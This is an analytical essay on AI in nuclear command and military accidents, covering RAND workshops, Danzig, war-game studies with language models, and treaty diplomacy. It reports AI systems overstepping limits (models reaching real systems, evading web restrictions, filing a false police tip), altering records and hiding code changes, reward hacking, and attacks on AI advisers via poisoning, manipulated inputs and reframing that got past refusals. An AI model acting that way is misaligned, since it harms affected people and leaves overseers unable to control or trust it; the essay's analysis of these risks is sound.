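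Researchers who worry about an AI race now make this argument too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists AI that can locate warheads and submarines among its reasons not to rush to build machines that match people at most tasks. It says the risk of nuclear instability from fast AI development deserves more attention.

Horowitz, writing in the spring of 2026, thought there was still too little evidence to say how AI would affect nuclear stability. Armed forces had barely begun to use recent AI in this field, and he could make logical arguments on both sides. He expected people to trust a technology too much at first, then too little even though it had improved, until eventually their expectations matched what it could do. Participants in the RAND workshops had also thought the most dangerous time would come just after AI made something new possible.

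He did predict that countries confident in their second-strike forces would have little reason to take risks with AI, while those that feared losing their weapons might let machines handle more of the warning and response. This adds a step to Geist and Lohn's argument. If American tracking software frightens a weaker nuclear state, that state may automate its own forces to save time, and a mistake by its software could then start the war the state was trying to deter.

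## AI advice in nuclear decisions

Geist and Lohn's second case was a decision support system, an AI that advises leaders in a nuclear crisis but has no connection to the missiles. It might estimate how an enemy would react to a blockade, for example, or whether unusual bomber flights were an exercise or preparation for war. A person would still make every decision. Geist and Lohn thought that such a system could do at least parts of this job by 2040, and that it could help start a war if leaders trusted it too much.

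Geist and Lohn thought it unlikely that the United States would let software control its nuclear launchers directly. Using AI for advice was more contentious at the RAND workshops. Some participants wanted to keep computers out of nuclear decisions altogether, and others thought this was unrealistic. The disagreement seemed to be partly generational, which suggested to Geist and Lohn that the leaders of 2040 would be more willing to give up some control.

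### How the software would earn trust

Geist and Lohn noted that after AlphaGo, DeepMind had begun working on StarCraft, a computer game in which players manage supplies, build bases and fight. They thought that by 2040 AI might also be better than people at parts of military war games. They expected that commanders who had seen this would probably treat AI suggestions as at least equal to those of human advisers. Everyday software that plans car journeys and answers emails would make commanders even more comfortable with AI advice.

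DeepMind's program reached the StarCraft milestone early, outranking 99.8 per cent of the game's ranked players in 2019. But winning a game only shows that the software is good at that game. Nobody could check a nuclear adviser against real outcomes, as the makers of a weather program can do every day, because there has never been a nuclear exchange, since the only nuclear attacks in history were on a country that had no nuclear weapons.

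Developers could train the software on simulations and war games instead. These contain their designers' assumptions, so if the designers expect Russia to back down after a limited strike, the software will learn to predict that. Geist and Lohn pointed out that human advisers have no experience of nuclear war either. But a president knows this about a general, and can ask another general who disagrees. If a program gives a 17 per cent chance of retaliation, the president may mistake a figure based on its designers' assumptions for a measurement.

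Some participants thought that interpreting a nuclear crisis was such a broad task that any machine better at it than people would be better than people at everything. If they were right, a good AI adviser would not be possible before general AI, but governments could still buy a bad one sooner. Others were uneasy about using AI for anything nuclear because they had seen earlier algorithms for related purposes make mistakes and prove unable to weigh the emotional and ethical side of a decision.

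### Deceiving the adviser

Geist and Lohn expected enemies to try to make an AI give bad advice in a nuclear crisis, because they could gain a great deal from it. Nobody gains much, by comparison, when a driver's navigation software goes wrong. Geist and Lohn described AI advisers as vulnerable to hacking, corrupted training data and manipulated inputs.

A hacker could corrupt the AI's advice without touching the AI itself, by changing the data it receives or altering its answer before it reaches the screen. A government would guard such a system closely, but the system would also be one of the most valuable targets in the world.

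An enemy could corrupt the training data by using an insider, breaking into the computers that store it, or planting false examples in public sources. It could also corrupt the data openly, by setting a false precedent with its own behavior. Armies have long misled human analysts this way. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal in 1973, and many Israeli officers mistook the build-up before the October attack for another one. Software trained on years of harmless exercises might make the same mistake.

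Manipulated inputs work on a system that is already trained, as when small changes to a picture make a recognition program mislabel it. To fool an AI that advises on nuclear decisions, an enemy might have to move its forces in a certain pattern or release statements in a certain order. This is harder than changing pixels because the enemy may not know what information the system receives. But the enemy doesn't need access to the system, since a trick that fools one model often fools a similar one.

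Language models make this last weakness easier to imagine. An AI adviser that reads foreign speeches, news reports and intercepted messages may be reading text the enemy wrote. Attackers already hide instructions in web pages and emails to misdirect commercial AI systems.

Geist and Lohn also worried about an enemy that wrongly believed it could fool the adviser. The enemy might think it had found a pattern of launches and flight paths that the software would mistake for harmless, and attack in the belief that no retaliation would follow. With missile tracking, they had feared that a rival would overestimate the AI, but with AI advice the danger is that its owner overestimates it or an enemy underestimates it.

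An all-out attack on this basis seems unlikely. The attacker would be risking its cities on a trick it could not test, and human officers watching the same radar screens might notice the deception. Smaller gambles are more plausible. A government might seize an island because it expects its rival's software to rate the move as too minor to answer, but the rival's president could disagree and respond.

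Geist and Lohn wanted governments to test any such system by having people attack it. They admitted that testers would have to think of everything an enemy might try, which is impossible, but every other military system has the same problem.

### Perimetr and SAPE

The link between AI and military strategy is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon suggested that chess programs would lead to machines that could make strategic decisions in simplified military operations. The US Air Force supported the first working AI programs a few years later. At RAND, Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine" that would retaliate automatically if its computers detected an unacceptable provocation. He meant it as an example of how not to conduct nuclear strategy, but novelists and filmmakers liked the idea.

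The superpowers mostly did not automate nuclear retaliation. Their leaders wanted to keep control of launch decisions, and automatic retaliation would not have helped calm a crisis. The exception was a Soviet system called Perimetr. Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles would kill them before they could order a response. They reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", that would launch the surviving missiles if it could not contact the leadership. They chose Perimetr instead, which would pass launch authority to commanders in the field, so a person always had to take part.

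Perimetr might have made an accidental war less likely, because leaders who are sure that someone will retaliate after their death have less reason to fire at the first alarm. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could not have deterred an American attack. The human role was also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because commanders who had lost contact with Moscow would have had few ways to check the system's information. Russian media have reported that Perimetr still exists and uses some kind of AI, though, as with Status-6, the AI label may not mean much.

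In survey experiments published in 2025, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people with less control (cited in Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). A weak nuclear state could therefore see giving up control as an advantage.

The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE) was closer to the adviser that Geist and Lohn had in mind, since it would have planned attacks on Soviet launchers for bomber crews to carry out. It was part of a larger set of systems that could have severely threatened the Soviet arsenal if they had all worked. Because the launchers might move before anyone finished checking a plan, people would have been under pressure to accept it, which could have given SAPE a lot of influence over the decision.

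### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

Geist and Lohn also saw ways AI could help, most clearly in early warning. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Software that compared the satellite data with other sensors and with earlier false alarms might have caught the mistake.

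AI is probably better suited to early warning than to advice on escalation, because more training data exists for warning. Countries launch satellites and test missiles every year, so developers can train systems on many real launches and harmless reflections. But they have no example of a nuclear attack, and Petrov's best reason to doubt the alarm came from his ideas about American strategy, which sensors could not have provided.

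Even a much better warning system would give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system gives a convincing false alarm once every 20 years and that a real attack comes once every 2,000 years. Over 2,000 years there would be 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If AI cut false alarms by 90 per cent, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false, and officers who had learned to trust the system might be less willing than Petrov to doubt it.

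Better intelligence could also stop countries from preparing attacks in secret, which would give their neighbours less to fear. Allies that could see for themselves that no attack was being prepared would need less reassurance from Washington, and the United States could perhaps manage with a smaller arsenal, which would reassure Russia and China. Geist and Lohn thought this could greatly reduce the risk of war over time, but only if every side had equally good intelligence, none of them was planning to attack, and their confidence in the system was justified.

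A country with worse intelligence than its rival would feel exposed, and satellites that reveal preparations for an attack can also find missile launchers. Geist and Lohn added that a government confident in its ability to predict escalation might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

The workshops also discussed using AI to check compliance with arms control treaties. One group suggested that an AI could run a whole arms control agreement, monitoring the parties and ruling on violations without human input. Using AI to check satellite images for new silos is sensible, but letting it judge violations is much less so, because a government accused of cheating would have every reason to say the software was wrong.

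The dangerous period just after AI takes on a new job might pass if the system eventually made fewer errors than people. Geist and Lohn hoped that governments would develop the system in peacetime and wait to use it until they understood its limits. But developers keep replacing their models. A new version may fix old mistakes and introduce others, so the dangerous period could start again with each update.

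#### Sharing the algorithm

Their most optimistic idea was to give a rival a copy of the software that advises on escalation. The rival could then see what would provoke a response and would be less likely to start a war by mistake. But it could also work out how far it could go without provoking a response, or look for ways to fool the system. Geist and Lohn replied that a well-designed system should be safe even if the enemy has it, because the enemy may steal it anyway. They took this principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes in 1883.

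The comparison with codes is weak. A cipher can survive publication because its users keep a key secret and can change it. Today's AI models have nothing like a key, and someone with a copy can privately try millions of inputs until one works. The rival also couldn't tell whether its copy was the version in use, or how much attention the president paid to its advice. Governments could share something simpler, such as which decisions they use AI for and who must check its advice.

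### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can now test how an AI behaves in a simulated crisis. Payne summarises two early studies, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had language models run several countries in a simplified conflict and found that a number of the models tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Their behaviour also depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario, and they adjusted little to different kinds of opponent.

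In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Google's Gemini played ruthlessly, OpenAI's models cooperated even when it hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude played flexibly. The game was abstract and did not involve nuclear weapons, but the results suggested that models from different companies would give different advice.

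Payne then simulated a nuclear crisis in much more detail. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from its announcement. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew.

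| How far the model went | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages are less precise than they look, because each model played a side only 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Gemini's 7 per cent is one case, and GPT-5.2's 14 per cent is two. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the accident rule turned a less extreme choice into all-out war.

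Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of those games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

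The models' predictions are probably more relevant to a real adviser than their choices, because an adviser's job is to predict what the enemy will do. The predictions were fairly accurate until a deadline approached. In one game GPT-5.2 generally showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini expected it to use only conventional forces on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned it into an all-out attack. In another game Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. This resembles the false precedent that Geist and Lohn had warned about.

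The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often a real adviser would recommend nuclear weapons. The models played leaders in a contest that somebody had to win, and they had no real population to protect. People also take risks in games that they would avoid in life, and the experiment had no human players for comparison. Payne acknowledged that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain some of the difference. All three companies have since released newer models.

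*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a simpler test of nine models. Two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called "oranium". In each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Levels 6 to 8 are conventional military operations, level 9 is publicly preparing nuclear weapons, and level 10 is launching them. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The researchers gave the models the same situation in different languages, so that any difference in the final round had to come from the language, and in the paper's title they recommend asking in Japanese.

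In this game, a launch destroys Beta and wins the game for Alpha with no risk of retaliation, so the result provides little evidence about deterrence between nuclear powers. It is more worrying that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the question as a move in an academic game. Officials who use a model to prepare a war game could therefore get advice that it would refuse to give in a real crisis, without noticing that a safeguard had stopped working.

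Researchers are also developing standard tests, such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Such experiments are useful for finding weaknesses. If a model's advice changes with the language or wording of a question, a government has good reason not to rely on it. But a model that passes may still have weaknesses that nobody thought to test for, and the results may not apply if a government trains its own adviser on secret data and gives it different instructions.

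### Commitments to human control

On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru. The statement is a political commitment with no means of verification, and covers only the decision to use the weapons. It would allow Geist and Lohn's AI adviser, because a person always makes the final decision. It would also allow Perimetr, at least in the form they described.

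France and Britain have a broader policy. They promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", and the word "informing" seems to cover advice. But involvement could mean anything from checking the evidence independently to reading a summary on a screen. Danzig had already questioned in 2018 how much a person in the loop can control.

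In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* of 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system through which governments command nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies against letting AI start decisions on nuclear use by itself, and to explain how they would carry them out. Such resolutions are not legally binding. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the resolution was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks.

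The United Nations resolution on AI and nuclear weapons passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record shows that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Four of them had already made their own promises not to let machines launch missiles, but the resolution covered much more than the launch decision. It repeatedly called for the elimination of nuclear weapons, which the nuclear-armed states resist. On a related resolution about military AI, the American delegation objected to moving towards central control of the technology. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) blamed the limits of the nuclear resolution on rivalry,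 uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

Talks continued in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, at the first UN meeting devoted to military AI and international security. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that most of the discussion was about conventional war. Many participants still insisted that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and some worried that AI would leave people less time to decide.

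The United States and China have made more progress with each other. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This could be more useful than another general promise, because if a warning system or an adviser does something strange, calling the other side may be the quickest way to find out whether an attack is really coming.

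Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but involvement is weaker than control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

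On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. At their conference, they also warned about adding AI to nuclear command systems, according to an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

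## Accidents and loss of control in the pursuit of superiority

Geist and Lohn examined two uses of AI in nuclear strategy. Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette* covers more technologies, including synthetic biology and autonomous systems, and is mostly about unintended harm. Danzig accepted that the United States had strong reasons to want better weapons than its enemies, but argued that superiority is "not synonymous with security", because an invention can go wrong and hurt the country that made it.

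Danzig used "loss of control" to mean accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which arise when systems interact in ways their designers did not plan. He expected the American armed forces and intelligence agencies to experience all three.

### Why a military lead does not prevent accidents

The usual argument for superiority is that it deters attacks, since an enemy that expects to lose will probably not start a war. Danzig wrote in CNAS's summary of the report that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". It works by changing people's minds, so it has no effect on a software fault.

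Danzig also argued that superiority makes accidents more likely. Other countries nearly always copy a new technology soon after it appears, and many of them will have lower safety standards and spend less on meeting them. Their accidents can still harm Americans. In June 2017, for example, Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread around the world within hours, stopped work at ports run by the Danish shipping company Maersk, and hit Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft.

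New systems also interact with those already in use, including those of rivals. Ten systems form 45 possible pairs, and 20 form 190. Most pairs will never cause trouble, but nobody can test them all, especially when rivals keep their best systems secret.

The makers of a technology can also misunderstand it. In March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll and expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would add nothing to it. The fallout contaminated more than 600 people, whom a bigger lead over the Soviet Union would not have protected. The figure comes from Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), an article based partly on an interview with Danzig.

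Danzig admitted that nobody can reliably estimate these risks. This is a serious gap in his argument, because a government might sensibly accept a small increase in accidents in return for a large gain in deterrence. He also saw no obvious way to stop the risks from growing, which was probably too pessimistic. Airliners have become far safer since the 1950s even though they have also become far more complicated. But armed forces will find it harder to improve in the same way, because airlines share accident reports across borders and nobody is usually trying to confuse their equipment.

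### How machine learning fails

Three weeks after Danzig's report came out, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz described AI's weaknesses in more detail in CNAS's primer. They were especially interested in failures that can occur even when every part of a system is working.

| Failure | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effect | The goal leaves out something important | An imagined cleaning robot knocks over a vase |
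| Reward hacking | The system finds a loophole in the way its makers score it | A Tetris program pauses the game so that it never loses |
| Unsuitable training data | The system meets conditions that its training did not cover | An Alexa device mishears a toddler's request for a song and searches for adult content |
| System accident | Several systems interact badly | Two pricing programs push a textbook's price above $23 million |
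| Human-machine failure | The user misunderstands the system | A Tesla driver dies in a crash on Autopilot in 2016 |

Reward hacking is the least familiar of these, and engineers who test only for broken parts would miss it. A program in a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same targets because this scored more points than finishing the race. Another program deleted the files that held the correct answers to its test and received a perfect score. Scharre and Horowitz pointed out that a program assigned to keep malware off a network might take the computers offline, or lock out the staff, since people often let malware in.

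Armed forces also have more trouble with training data than companies do, because they cannot practise in a real war the way a self-driving car can practise on public roads. Danzig made the same point about testing, arguing that some faults will probably show up only in battle because the enemy will try to do something unexpected.

Opponents can also cause failures deliberately. Researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign, and an image-recognition program read it as a 45-mph speed limit sign. An army could prepare such tricks long before enemy drones arrived. Scharre and Horowitz still expected governments to use AI because its advantages are too great to ignore, just as governments use computers that can be hacked. They recommended that the US government spend more on AI safety research.

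The studies' best example of unpredictable software was a 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, which made 4 million mistaken trades in 45 minutes and lost $460 million. The software did not use machine learning. Regulators found that a technician had installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, where an old function started running again. Staff had received automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the losses worse.

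### Flash crashes and a "flash war"

The textbook in the table had two sellers on Amazon, and neither seller's pricing program was faulty. The biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed the price, worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each round of changes multiplied the price by about 1.27, so a $50 book would cost more than $20 million after 55 rounds. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, so either seller could have stopped the increase weeks earlier if they had checked the price.

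Stock markets are much faster. On 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Regulators have since relied on "circuit breakers", which pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. More than 1,200 tripped on one day in 2015.

Scharre applied this to war in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Armed forces want machines that react faster than the enemy's, but two such machines might escalate a fight before anyone could intervene, and battlefields have no circuit breakers to stop them. He called such an escalation a "flash war". If two countries' network-defense programs each treated the other's activity as an attack and responded more strongly, each response would seem to confirm that the other side was attacking.

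A stock exchange has authority over all its traders and can cancel trades, as American exchanges did after the 2010 crash. Nobody has such authority over two armies or can undo a missile strike. But fighting is harder to escalate rapidly than trading, because aircraft take hours to arrive and ammunition runs out. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace and electronic warfare. Scharre and Horowitz had also placed the danger there, though no known conflict has started this way.

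The textbook pricing case also suggests that one side can limit the damage alone. If either seller had set a maximum price, the other's program would also have stopped raising its price, at no more than about 27 per cent above that limit. A country could similarly require a person's approval before its software responds beyond a certain level, without needing the enemy's agreement. Commanders might reject such a limit because their forces could take losses while waiting for approval.

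### The limits of a human in the loop

Officials often respond to these worries by promising to keep a human in the loop, so that a person has the final say on important actions. Danzig thought this safeguard had "little and declining benefit".

His main reason is that most pilots and ship captains now learn about the enemy from screens, after software has combined and interpreted the data. Breaking Defense gave the example of a program that mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. An officer who sees only the program's labels cannot check them independently. Advisers to NTI later raised a similar concern about nuclear weapons, saying that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient" if new technologies make the information unreliable.

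The person may also have too little time or practice. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as hostile. Its operators could have stopped the launch but did not in time, and both airmen died. The US Army then ordered its batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and turned automatic mode back on, which led to the death of a US Navy pilot. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, a sensor fault made the autopilot switch off and left a junior pilot in control without the usual protections. He pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people died.

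Danzig used the outbreak of the First World War as his historical example. When the Kaiser asked to fight Russia without attacking France, his generals told him that changing the railway timetables would throw the army into chaos. The plan may have been more flexible than they said, since the general who had run the railway section later argued in a book that it could have been changed. This arguably makes the example stronger, because the Kaiser was the human in the loop and could not tell whether his experts were right.

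The best counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983. In *Army of None*, Scharre explains that Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but that Soviet ground radars had detected nothing. Petrov could compare the satellite warning with this second source himself. In a modern command centre, software might combine the two into a single estimate and hide the disagreement.

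Calling the benefit "little" therefore seems too strong as a general rule, because a person can be a good safeguard when they have separate evidence, enough time and real freedom to refuse. Calling it "declining" is easier to defend, because faster weapons and automatic analysis tend to take away the separate evidence and the time.

### Planning, design and cooperation

Danzig wanted the Pentagon to shift some of its effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents. This means deciding in advance who would contain a failure and how the armed forces would work without the failed system. This proposal fits the Belfer lesson that safety bodies need money and authority, but Danzig insisted more strongly that some failures will happen anyway.

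He also wanted engineers to think about failure and recovery while they design a system, since adding protection later is very expensive, as the insecurity of ordinary computers shows. Red teams should look for mistakes the designers missed. Some technologies could have a built-in off switch, which can limit an accident but does not prevent copying. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was set to stop spreading after a certain date, but by then it had reached computers in many other countries and researchers had taken it apart.

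Experts disagree about how far good design can prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are "normal" in complex, tightly connected systems, a view close to Danzig's. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead puts much of the blame on the way armed forces buy and develop software. One of its cases is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors after touch-screen steering controls confused the destroyer's crew. The Navy later decided to bring back physical throttles, so at least part of the problem had a simple solution.

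In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that very conservative engineering was the main reason nuclear false alarms had not led to disaster. She recommended removing unnecessary complexity from the most important nuclear systems, but doubted that the Pentagon would do so. She also thought that poor management caused as many losses as technical flaws. Her argument suggests that better engineering could prevent some of the accidents Danzig described, but it gives little reason to expect fewer of them.

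Working with opponents is the hardest remedy. Danzig proposed shared controls, common contingency plans, norms, treaties and agreed systems for reporting accidents. He wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their technology, because their accidents could cause problems for Americans.

### Restraint and uncooperative rivals

One objection to caution is that it will help a less careful rival. Superior technology can be a great advantage in war. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how stealth, precision weapons and networked command contributed to a 100-hour ground victory over Iraq in 1991.

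Danzig could agree with this, since he was not asking the United States to give up its lead. The same war also supports his argument. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery there had been running for about 100 hours, and a small rounding error in its clock had grown over that time. The error made the software search the wrong area for the missile, and corrected software arrived the next day.

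But Danzig's remedies have drawbacks. Testing delays a weapon, backup systems cost money, and an enemy may learn to trigger an off switch. His reply works best for measures that also make a weapon more reliable in battle, as a better clock would have done, and less well where safety and speed conflict, as with the Patriot's automatic mode.

Rivals may also refuse to cooperate, or may agree and then cheat. Danzig responded to this concern by pointing to nuclear arms control. It was slow and imperfect, but far fewer states have nuclear weapons than people feared in the 1960s, and rivals set up hotlines and inspections. Treaties don't fully explain the low number, because American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also gave those countries less reason to build their own bombs.

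The Soviet Union's behaviour after Chernobyl supports both sides. In April 1986 it said nothing publicly about the reactor accident until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, states had negotiated a convention requiring early warning of such accidents, and the Soviet Union signed it. Governments hide their own accidents out of embarrassment, but they can also see the value of being told about accidents in other countries.

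Communication with China has been unreliable. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 closely resembles Danzig's proposal, but it will be useful only if both governments answer when the other calls.

### Unintended actions by AI models in 2026

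In 2018 Danzig and Scharre had to rely mostly on accidents with older technology, but several AI developers have since reported accidents of their own. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had also disclosed that its models reached real systems during safety testing.

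Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, described a second set of cases. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, used link-shortening services to avoid limits on their web access, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic found minimal harm and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones.

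Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms in general. The model used a form on a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia to tell the police that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the tip, dated 18 July, went into spam and never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

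These cases fit Danzig's argument quite well. Capable people ran the tests, some of which were supposed to make AI safer, and failed to foresee how a model, its instructions and a live website would interact. Nobody was watching closely enough to intervene when the tip went out, and the police spam filter did more to prevent harm than Anthropic's controls. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) also reported that the White House had directed AI companies to secure their systems.

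But the cases are weak evidence about war, because they involved commercial developers and caused little damage. Anthropic's list also does not show how often such actions occur. Nor do the cases test Danzig's claim that rivals will be more careless, since a company that publishes its accidents can look worse than one that hides them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both slowed or paused some of their work, but that neither was stopping.

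### An AI with its own ends

Some AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean an AI that pursues its own ends and resists people who try to correct it. Danzig used the term for a danger that does not require the AI to have such motives. He considered a hostile military AI an extreme case and thought simple error was far more likely. Scharre, writing in Foreign Affairs in 2019, similarly saw "no need to fear a robot uprising" and worried more about people rushing to use unsafe systems.

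The difference affects which safeguards will work. An off switch is good protection against a faulty program, but an AI with its own goals might try to disable the switch. Reward hacking falls between the two, because the program works against its makers' intentions even when it isn't trying to escape their control.

In a September 2026 assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its models had kept to the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had not hidden evidence or coordinated with other agents. This behavior is much closer to the kind of accident Danzig described. But the models' ignorance that the situation was real does not fully explain it. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

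Other research has found behaviour closer to the second danger. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model follows "its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. Anthropic's case studies include agents that altered records or hid a change to code. Accident investigators normally rely on a system's logs, but if an AI may alter records, they would need a copy of the logs that it cannot reach.

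## How the studies reached governments and AI governance research

Danzig wanted officials to plan for accidents, and the other authors also wrote mainly for people in government. Governments later did some of what the authors recommended, but this alone is weak evidence of influence because many people were giving the same officials similar advice in 2017 and 2018.

The strongest evidence is documented use, where someone explains that they acted on a study or agreed with its argument. Citations are weaker evidence because people often cite work they have only skimmed. Another kind of evidence is "shared people", where an author or sponsor of a study later worked on the policy. They may have brought the study's ideas with them, but they would probably have held those ideas anyway. The weakest evidence is timing, where a policy resembles an earlier recommendation but nothing else connects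 the two.

### The Pentagon's strategy and its AI centre

The Pentagon released a new National Defense Strategy in January 2018, six months after the Belfer study and two months after Kania's. As the Congressional Research Service (CRS) noted, the strategy named AI as one of the technologies that would help the United States "fight and win the wars of the future".

The public summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy names no sources. Elbridge Colby, who led the work on the strategy, is the one personal link. He was a fellow at CNAS until 2017 and returned there in 2018, but he worked on war between great powers, not AI. The summary lists AI alongside autonomy, robotics, advanced computing and big data, which the Pentagon had been pursuing under the Third Offset since 2014. The Pentagon therefore already knew about AI, and the overlap in timing between the studies and the strategy is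 probably a coincidence.

None of the studies can have been the origin of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which Patrick Shanahan, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up in June 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces and coordinate large AI projects. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for the naval research organisation CNA (which is separate from CNAS), Ilachinski (2020) traced the idea to October 2016. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended a central, well-funded organisation for AI that month, nine months before the Belfer study.

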